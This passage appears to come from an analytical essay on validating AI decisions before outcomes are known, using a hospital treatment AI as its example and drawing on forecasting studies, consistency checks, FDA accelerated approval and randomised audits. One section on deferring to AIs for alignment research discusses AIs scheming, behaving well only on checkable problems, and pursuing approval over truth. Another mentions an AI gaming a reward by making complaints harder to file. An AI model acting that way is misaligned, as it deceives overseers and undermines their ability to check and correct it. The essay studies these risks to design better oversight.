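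Differences between decision-makers can partly make up for missing outcomes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied New York City judges who decided which defendants to release before trial. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. But some judges release many more people than others, and defendants are assigned to judges roughly at random. The researchers therefore started with the people whom lenient judges had released, had an algorithm choose which of them to jail as well, and compared the remaining crime with that under stricter judges. They estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by about a quarter without jailing more people.

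The comparison works because a lenient judge had released the defendants whom the algorithm would jail, so their outcomes were known. It couldn't test an algorithm that would release people whom every judge had jailed. The hospital has the same problem with drug combinations that none of its cardiologists would choose. Gottesman and colleagues say that "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried" and advise researchers to stay close to what doctors already do. An AI that followed this advice could help an average doctor match the best ones, but the hospital would lose any benefit from plans that no doctor had thought of.

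### Forecasts about questions with known answers

An AI's predictions are easier to check than its decisions. An election has one result, whatever the AI predicted, so anyone can score the forecast once the votes are counted.

A backtest asks an AI to predict past events using only information from before a cut-off date. It gives results immediately, even for long-term questions. The hospital could train an AI on records up to 2018 and ask it which patients would be alive in 2023. But a backtest is valid only if no later information has reached the AI, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that such leaks are common and hard to exclude. The training data may contain the answer. A search restricted to old web pages may return pages that were edited after the cut-off, or rank pages by what later turned out to matter.

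Even the way questions are selected can reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher collects questions of the form "Will this happen before 2040?" and keeps only those already settled by 2026. Nearly all the answers must be yes, because a "no" usually can't be confirmed until 2040.

A small leak can change which forecaster looks better. If an AI would get 70% of yes-or-no questions right without leaks, and leaks reveal the answers to a fifth of them, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. It would then seem better than a person who got 74% right without help.

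Live tournaments avoid these leaks because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, people and AI systems answer the same questions. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring but 20 points a year before that.

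This is strong evidence that AI can now forecast events over a few months about as well as the best people. It is less clear whether it can forecast over decades. Someone can do well on a three-month question by reading the news carefully and remembering that most things don't change in three months. Those habits help less with a question about 2050, which depends more on understanding what drives slow changes.

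Skill at forecasting months ahead is therefore a proxy for skill at forecasting decades ahead, and few forecasters have the records on both that we need to validate it. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no short-term advantage. These results give some reason to think short-term skill carries over, but they come from two topics and from human forecasters.

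An AI that forecasts well may still make poor decisions. To choose a treatment, it has to predict what would happen under each option, but only the forecast for the chosen option can be scored. An AI could predict very accurately which patients will survive under their doctors' care and still be badly wrong about how patients would do under its own treatment plans.

### Finding errors without knowing the answer

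Sometimes we can tell that an AI has made a mistake without knowing the right answer, because its answers contradict each other. If it gives a patient a 70% chance of being alive in three years and a 75% chance of being alive in five, at least one number is wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed testing AI in this way in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They chose three tasks in which people can't easily judge the answers:

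| Task | Rule | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating chess positions | Equivalent positions have the same value | A chess engine judged a position good for one side and an equivalent one bad for it |
| Forecasting | A sporting record can only stay the same or improve | GPT-4 predicted that records would get worse in some years |
| Deciding on bail | A longer criminal record shouldn't help the defendant | An AI judge granted bail only after the researchers added a serious crime |

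A contradiction doesn't show that an AI is worse than the person it would replace. The chess engine broke the rule even though it played far better than any human, and doctors contradict themselves too. To compare them, the hospital would have to run the same checks on its cardiologists. It could instead use the contradictions to find the kinds of patients for whom the AI is unreliable.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues measured the severity of a contradiction by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose an AI gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win. If it will bet at those odds, someone can sell it a 60-cent ticket on each party that pays $1 if that party wins. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, for a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents. We also know before the election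 that at least one forecast is too high by 10 percentage points or more.

The researchers found that forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate once the answers were known. They published a set of questions that resolve by 2028, which should help test the method over a longer period. But as with Schultzberg's pooled data, a correlation across models of different ability doesn't show that making a given model more consistent would make it more accurate.

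Consistent answers can also all be wrong. An AI that predicts survival from cholesterol alone could rank every treatment plan without contradicting itself while ignoring the risk of bleeding. A forecaster who gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance always passes the election test. If developers train an AI to pass such checks, it may learn to be consistent without becoming more accurate. The checks are most useful if the AI has never trained on them, but even then they can reveal errors but can't confirm that its answers are right.

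### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Expert review can catch mistakes that consistency checks miss, because experts know things about the world. But experts who read a plan have to predict how it will turn out, and we can test their predictions if someone then carries out the plan.

In an earlier study, experts on language technology rated research ideas from an AI as more novel than ideas from human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave 43 researchers each a random idea, written by either a person or an AI. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about the result. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

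Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's ideas lost their original lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures. A university that funded projects by their ratings as written proposals would have favoured the AI's ideas without getting better projects.

The study used a 2024 AI model, so it is weak evidence of how good AI research ideas are now. It is better evidence about reviewers, who credited the AI's ideas with benefits that disappeared once someone ran the experiments. Scores given after the experiments are still opinions, and a few dozen projects are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely. But reviewers who had seen experimental results were judging something much closer to the true outcome.

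With a more capable AI, reviewers might instead underrate ideas they don't understand, and those ideas would then score higher after execution. The hospital could check for this by asking cardiologists to rate the AI's plans in advance and later comparing the ratings with survival. Until it does, it can't tell whether the ratings are too high or too low.

### Judging the process instead of the result

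In process-based review, reviewers judge whether each step of the work is sound, without waiting for the result. This avoids penalising the AI for bad luck and can prevent it from gaining anything by interfering with the result. For example, if developers reward an AI programmer when users don't complain, it can do well by making complaints harder to file. It gains nothing from this if developers instead reward it only for code that reviewers approve before anyone runs it, although it may still learn to write code that merely looks good.

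The evidence for this approach is best where people can check each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two reward models that chose among an AI's solutions to mathematics problems. The model trained on whether final answers were right picked a correct solution for 72% of problems, and the model trained on people's labels for every step did so for 78%. But a step in a mathematical solution is much easier to check than the weight an AI gives to a patient's kidney function.

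When reviewers can't follow a step, they can reject it if it looks wrong. This guards against harmful decisions, but it also loses lives if the best decisions look wrong. Suppose the AI proposes strange-looking treatment plans for 200 of every 1,000 patients. Of these plans, 150 raise the patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points and 50 lower it by 20. If the hospital follows all of them, it saves 15 patients and loses 10, a net gain of 5. If reviewers block all 50 harmful plans but also 100 of the good ones, the net gain is still 5.

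If the AI improves so that ordinary plans replace 40 of its harmful ones, leaving only 10, the hospital would gain 13 patients by following every plan, but still only 5 if reviewers kept blocking 100 good ones. This kind of review forgoes more benefit as the AI gets better, unless the reviewers improve too. A committee would probably have rejected AlphaGo's 37th move, which commentators took for a mistake.

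Process review can still be a good idea. A hospital that doesn't yet know how many of the strange plans are harmful may reasonably give up some benefit to avoid a disaster. It can then test the rejected plans in a trial and use the outcomes to check whether the reviewers were right.

### Trusting an AI's alignment research

For some decisions, nobody can run that trial. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many AI companies plan to hand much of it to AI, and must then decide whether to believe the results. Suppose an AI concludes that a new training method will keep a far more capable successor safe. If the AI is wrong, people might find out only once the successor is too powerful to stop.

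The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can evaluate it. Some of it resembles ordinary science, where experiments or formal proofs can expose a bad idea, and he thinks people can probably evaluate an AI's work there about as well as they do in biology or physics. Other questions are closer to philosophy or to predicting the distant future, and people have a worse record of settling them. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without first needing major advances on these harder questions. He also thinks research that makes AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, and he wants developers to hold back on capabilities.

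One objection to this view is that people can usually check an AI's claim that a safety argument overlooks something, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replies that the same problem arises in other sciences, where companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it, provided the AI isn't deliberately holding back. But a drug company eventually finds out that its AI missed something when the drug fails, whereas in alignment that failure may be the catastrophe the research was supposed to prevent.

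Josh Clymer is more hopeful about training. His *Training AI to do alignment research* responds to the worry that people who don't know how to do the research will train the AI to repeat their own mistakes. Clymer attributes this worry to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth and summarises it as "garbage-in, garbage-out". He proposes that graders reward good habits of inquiry instead of correct conclusions, by checking whether the AI changes its mind in response to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. To avoid just rewarding agreement, they would also use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment. Several AIs trained in slightly different ways would then debate a question such as whether to release a new model. Clymer thinks a developer should defer to them if this process reaches better conclusions than people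 would.

Clymer suggests checking whether the training works by withholding all data from after 2020 and testing whether the AI makes superhuman forecasts and rediscovers major results. This backtest would be invalid if any of the withheld data leaked. It also covers only discoveries that people have since recognised as correct, so an AI could pass and still be unreliable on questions that people have never settled.

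Critics commenting on the essay argue that the most dangerous errors are subtle ones that look like good work. One also objects that an AI may be able to distinguish original research from problems with known answers, and behave well only on those problems. Clymer concedes that the plan fails if the AI is seriously misaligned from the start, for instance if it pursues approval over truth. Developers would have to rule that out by other means.

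In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt discusses a more extreme step, letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and choosing a strategy. He considers this very dangerous and would much rather have more time, but he thinks it is probably the best option available if developers are in a great hurry. In that case, they should defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, roughly at the level of the best human experts, because more capable AIs are harder to check and more likely to be scheming (deceiving people in pursuit of their own aims).

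Greenblatt would judge these AIs mainly by testing their behaviour, once developers have ruled out scheming and anything else that would make the tests misleading. Some of the tests must show that good behaviour on work people can check carries over to work they can't. The first AIs wouldn't have to be perfect, because they could improve the alignment and judgement of the next ones. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but not that developers will know whether they are in it.

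This hope depends on the AIs recognising real improvements in their successors. If they share a blind spot with the people who trained them, they may pass it on while every test shows progress. Greenblatt acknowledges that the AIs might also struggle to evaluate their own work, and that the tests would differ massively from actual deference.

He says developers should defer only if their best guess is that deferring beats the alternatives, but he doesn't ask them to prove that it's safe. He warns that, because time is running out, deferring might become the best option while it is still extremely risky. An AI's good record on forecasts, experiments and held-out problems would better inform that guess, though all of that evidence comes from questions that people could eventually answer.

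## Can an AI's decisions be accepted provisionally while outcomes are awaited?

A hospital that can't wait five years could adopt the AI based on its proxy results, keep measuring survival, and return to the doctors' policy if the AI does worse. The United States has approved some drugs on similar terms since 1992, through accelerated approval.

### Approval first, confirmation later

The FDA created accelerated approval in response to the HIV crisis, when the usual trial standards delayed patients' access to new treatments. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) credits the pathway with early access to HIV drugs and to the leukaemia drug imatinib.

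For ordinary approval, a company must show that its drug improves how patients feel, function or survive, or that it improves a validated surrogate measure. For accelerated approval, the drug must treat a serious condition, but its effect on a surrogate need only be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The FDA also considers how severe and rare the disease is and whether patients have other treatments. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether the drug has the predicted benefit. If it doesn't, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

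The law sets no minimum size for the effect on the surrogate. In 2016, the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which muscles waste away because the body can't make enough of the protein dystrophin. Dystrophin stayed below 1% of the normal level in the trials, although key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise it to at least 10% before a benefit was reasonably likely.

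### What became of the drugs

One study followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, granted from 2013 to 2017, for a median of 6.3 years. According to AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval by then, 22% had been withdrawn for the approved use, and 15% were awaiting a decision. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial. The study's abstract, *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, reports that in 19 of the 46 cases the drug did not improve survival or quality of life, and that seven had no results yet. Of the 39 with results, 20 had therefore shown a benefit.

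Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers all 344 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2024, for any disease. The FDA had converted 54% of them to full approval, and 13% had failed and left the market. The other 32% were still in progress, most of them less than five years old. The organisation, which supports the pathway, treats conversion as confirmation that a drug works.

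The FDA often converts accelerated approvals to regular ones on the basis of another surrogate. AACR reports that of 48 cancer approvals converted between 2013 and 2023, 40% were based on longer survival and 44% on longer progression-free survival. Most of the rest were based on tumour shrinkage, and one was converted even though its confirmatory trial had failed. In 63% of the conversions, the new approval was for a different use from the original, often an earlier stage of treatment.

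A drug can help patients even if its trial finds no survival benefit. The trial may be too small to detect one, or patients in the control group may take the drug once their cancer gets worse. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues) examined 102 cancer approvals that had been converted to full approval and found a significant survival gain in only 33% of the confirmatory trials. But on a European scale that also considers side effects and quality of life, 47% of the trials that could be scored were rated as high benefit.

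Outside cancer, the FDA converted its provisional approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, to full approval even though the drug had missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated children improved by 2.6 points and children on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The FDA relied on improvements in secondary measures that families considered meaningful. Several patients later died of acute liver failure.

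Once the FDA has converted an accelerated approval to a full one, it has less power to make the company finish further trials, and withdrawing the drug becomes harder. A hospital that adopted an AI permanently on the basis of a second proxy would lose the same leverage over its supplier.

### What early access gained

Waiting for proof also shortens lives. One modelling study estimates that earlier access to cancer drugs gave about 911,000 American patients 263,000 extra years of life, an average of about three and a half months each. AJMC's *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* gives a range of 148,000 to 368,000 years under different assumptions. The drug industry has promoted this estimate, but independent researchers have also found a substantial gain. ecancer's *Accelerated cancer drug approvals deliver limited survival gains at high cost* reports their estimate of 76,000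 extra years for people on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Three drugs provided more than two thirds of that gain, and most of the others offered little or no survival benefit.

Provisional acceptance can therefore be worthwhile even if many of the accepted treatments fail. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval Under Review By US FDA* quotes FDA officials making a similar argument, worrying that if every approval were confirmed, "then the bar's too high".

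The number of tolerable failures depends on how much harm they do. Suppose the AI raises survival by six percentage points if the proxy is right and lowers it by two if the proxy is wrong. Using it early saves lives on average if the chance that the proxy is right exceeds 25%. If the loss would be 12 points instead, the chance must exceed 67%. People with an untreatable cancer may have little to lose from a drug that doesn't work. Heart attack patients have more to lose, because 75% of them already survive for five years under the doctors' policy.

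### Late trials and the reforms of 2022

Companies can sell a drug under accelerated approval while its confirmatory trial is unfinished, so a company that expects bad results has little reason to hurry. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had incomplete trials. Of these, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly 12 years late. From 2018 to 2021, public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials.

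Some delays have innocent causes. For example, once patients can get a drug from their doctor, few will join a trial that might give them a placebo. Tibau and colleagues found that accelerated approvals took a median of 2.8 years to convert to regular approval if the confirmatory trial had started before the accelerated approval, compared with 5.6 years if it hadn't. Drugs that improved survival also converted faster, in 2.2 years compared with 3.7 for those that didn't, so a long delay is some evidence that a drug doesn't improve survival.

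In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and to withdraw drugs through a faster procedure. Companies must report their progress about every 180 days. The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) sets three conditions: the trial must have a realistic completion date, have made enough progress to expect the company to meet that date, and have started enrolment.

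Withdrawals have become more common and probably faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six cancer approvals withdrawn between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. Companies have contested a withdrawal only three times. The two cases before the reform took 11 and 30 months, and the one after it took seven.

But companies can avoid these duties if the FDA grants regular approval on a surrogate from the start. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025. Most recent surrogate-based approvals were regular ones, which don't carry the same duty to run a confirmatory trial. The share of approvals with survival as the main endpoint fell from 40% in 2006–2010 to 18.7% in 2021–2025, while the share based on tumour response rose from 10% to 42.6%. *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing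 rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the FDA announced an initiative in October 2026 meant to make rare disease reviews more flexible.

### Provisional use of an AI

A hospital could adapt this arrangement to an AI, with some changes that the drug record suggests:

1. **A validated proxy for entry.** The AI must exceed a threshold that the hospital set in advance, on a proxy validated across trials of similar policies. This is stricter than "reasonably likely". The stricter standard makes sense because existing care is good and training may have taught the AI to exploit the proxy.
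2. **An outcome study that is under way at launch.** The hospital assigns patients to the AI or the doctors at random from the first day, before doctors and patients become convinced that the AI is better.
3. **A preset withdrawal rule.** The hospital decides beforehand which results would end the AI's use. Permission also expires if the study is late, so that the supplier gains nothing from delay.
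4. **A randomised audit.** Even after the first study has ended, a random share of patients continues to receive the doctors' treatment, so that survival under the two policies can still be compared.

A payer can impose similar terms. After the FDA approved aducanumab, Medicare agreed to cover drugs in its class only for patients in approved studies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*. An insurer could likewise pay for an AI's treatment plans only at hospitals that take part in the outcome study.

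To illustrate the withdrawal rule, suppose a network of hospitals treats 40,000 heart attack patients a year. It assigns a random 10% to the doctors' policy, under which 10% of patients die within a year, and the rest to the AI's policy. The network could agree to stop using the AI if the one-year death rate is more than one percentage point higher under the AI. With one year's patients, chance alone would trigger this rule about 2% of the time if the two policies had the same death rate. If the AI raised the death rate by two points, the rule would catch it about 98% of the time. The network would still need the five-year results, because some harm takes longer to appear.

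### What goes unseen without an audit

Suppose the network adopts every new version of the AI that does well enough on the proxy, and runs survival trials only for versions with unclear proxy results. It still records how many patients survive when the adopted versions make the decisions, but it no longer has a comparable group of patients whose doctors make them. If survival falls, the cause may be that patients were sicker that year rather than that the AI made worse decisions.

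Under Schultzberg's shipping rule, a company runs A/B tests only on changes about which the eval is uncertain. He proves that the results of those tests are compatible with any failure rate, from 0% to 100%, among the changes shipped without a test. He calls this a loss of observability. The original validation of the eval can't rule out a high failure rate either, because the relationship between the eval and the outcome may have changed since.

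He simulated what might happen if developers learned to exploit the eval. In each period, the company considered 150 changes. From the seventh period on, gains of more than two points on the eval began to reduce the benefit to users. The company kept shipping about 19 changes per period without a test, and 31% of them failed to help, although its rule was meant to keep that figure below 10%. A monitor that used only the tested changes detected the problem in 1.7% of simulations.

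When the company also A/B tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have shipped untested, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically after three and a half periods. It then went back to testing every change, which reduced the number of harmful changes shipped after the break from 59 to 23 per simulation. Using these test results to adjust the shipping threshold instead only reduced it to 31, because no threshold could bring the failure rate below 21% any more.

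Schultzberg does not specify what share a company should audit. The network may adopt only one or two versions of the AI a year, which is too few to audit a random sample of versions. It can instead audit a random sample of patients under every version.

### What the audit costs

Suppose the network wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in five-year survival from 75% under the doctors to 73% under the AI. The table shows how many patients the network needs, calculated with the earlier sample-size formula adjusted for groups of unequal size. The last column shows how many audited patients would die because they didn't get the AI's treatment, if the AI actually raises survival to 81%.

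| Share of patients audited | Patients treated under the doctors' policy | Time to enrol everyone | Deaths the AI would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,540 | 4.5 months | 450 |
| 10% | 4,100 | 1 year | 250 |
| 2% | 3,750 | 4.7 years | 230 |

If the AI is better, reducing the share of patients treated under the doctors' policy from 50% to 10% saves many lives. A further cut to 2% saves few more, because the comparison still needs at least about 3,700 of these patients, and at 2% the network takes nearly five years to enrol them. The network could keep 10% of patients under the doctors' policy in the first year, and 2% afterwards to watch for later changes.

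If the AI is better, the audited patients bear this loss. They get the same care as before the AI arrived, and choosing them by lottery is fairer than letting doctors choose, but some will die who could have been saved. The other patients bear the loss if the AI is worse. If survival fell by two percentage points, 720 more of the 36,000 patients the AI treats each year would die, and without an audit this could continue unnoticed. An audit needs roughly the same number of patients however widely the AI is used, but it protects more patients as use grows, so hospitals that use the same AI should pool their audits.

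The network can reduce avoidable deaths by auditing only patients for whom the AI and the doctors choose different treatments. Suppose they agree on 80% of patients. Among the other 20%, suppose survival is 35% under the doctors, and would be 25% under the harmful AI or 65% under the good one. The network would then need to audit only about 195 patients. If the AI is better, about 60 patients who could have lived would die, instead of 250.

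To find these patients, doctors have to write down a plan for every patient before they see the AI's choice. This would take up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, but it would keep the doctors in practice. If they only watched the AI for several years, their own decisions might get worse, and the AI would look better in the audit without having improved.

### When the tested version is no longer in use

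If the network enrols patients for a year and follows each of them for five, it will have complete results after six years. With a new version every year, the results for version 1 arrive as version 7 comes into use.

One answer is to freeze the AI until the results arrive. The results then apply to the system that patients are getting, though other treatments and the patients may have changed. But patients don't benefit from improvements while the AI is frozen. If each new version would have raised survival by one percentage point, freezing version 1 for six years would lead to 400 more deaths among the second year's patients, 800 among the third year's, and 6,000 in total. If the new versions only raise the proxy, freezing causes no extra deaths and may prevent harm. The network can't tell from the proxy results which is true.

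Another answer is to certify a class of versions, with limits on which drugs and doses they may use and for which patients. The audit would supply a survival result for each version after five years, and the network could then check whether the proxy had predicted it. The network would have few results at first, and it would always have to assume that the newest version resembles those from five or more years ago.

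Small updates can also add up. If each one changes the treatment of 2% of patients, version 7 could treat as many as 12% differently from version 1, and survival could differ by up to 12 percentage points. The network should compare each new version with the latest version that has known survival results, not just with its predecessor.

Frequent replacement also lets the supplier blame nearly any bad result on an old version. The certificate should include a condition that a bad result suspends the whole class until the supplier shows, with outcome data, that the current version doesn't have the same fault.

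The FDA already has a procedure for approving planned changes to AI medical devices in advance. The 2022 law that reformed accelerated approval also allowed the agency to approve predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer's plan describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, what results they must achieve, and what risks they bring. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need the FDA's review.

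For the network's AI, a plan might let the supplier retrain the system on new patient records but not add drugs or raise doses. It could require each new version to pass the proxy threshold, limit how many patients that version treats differently from the last version whose patients' survival is known, and require a return to the earlier version if early deaths rise. This allows faster updates than freezing the AI and is more precise than a general promise that future versions will be similar.

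However, the plan depends on good tests. If an AI reads scans, its manufacturer can test each update on stored scans with known diagnoses. Stored records are much less useful for testing an AI that chooses treatments, so the network would have to write the randomised audit into the plan. Even then, the five-year results would come too late for patients whose treatment a harmful version had already chosen.
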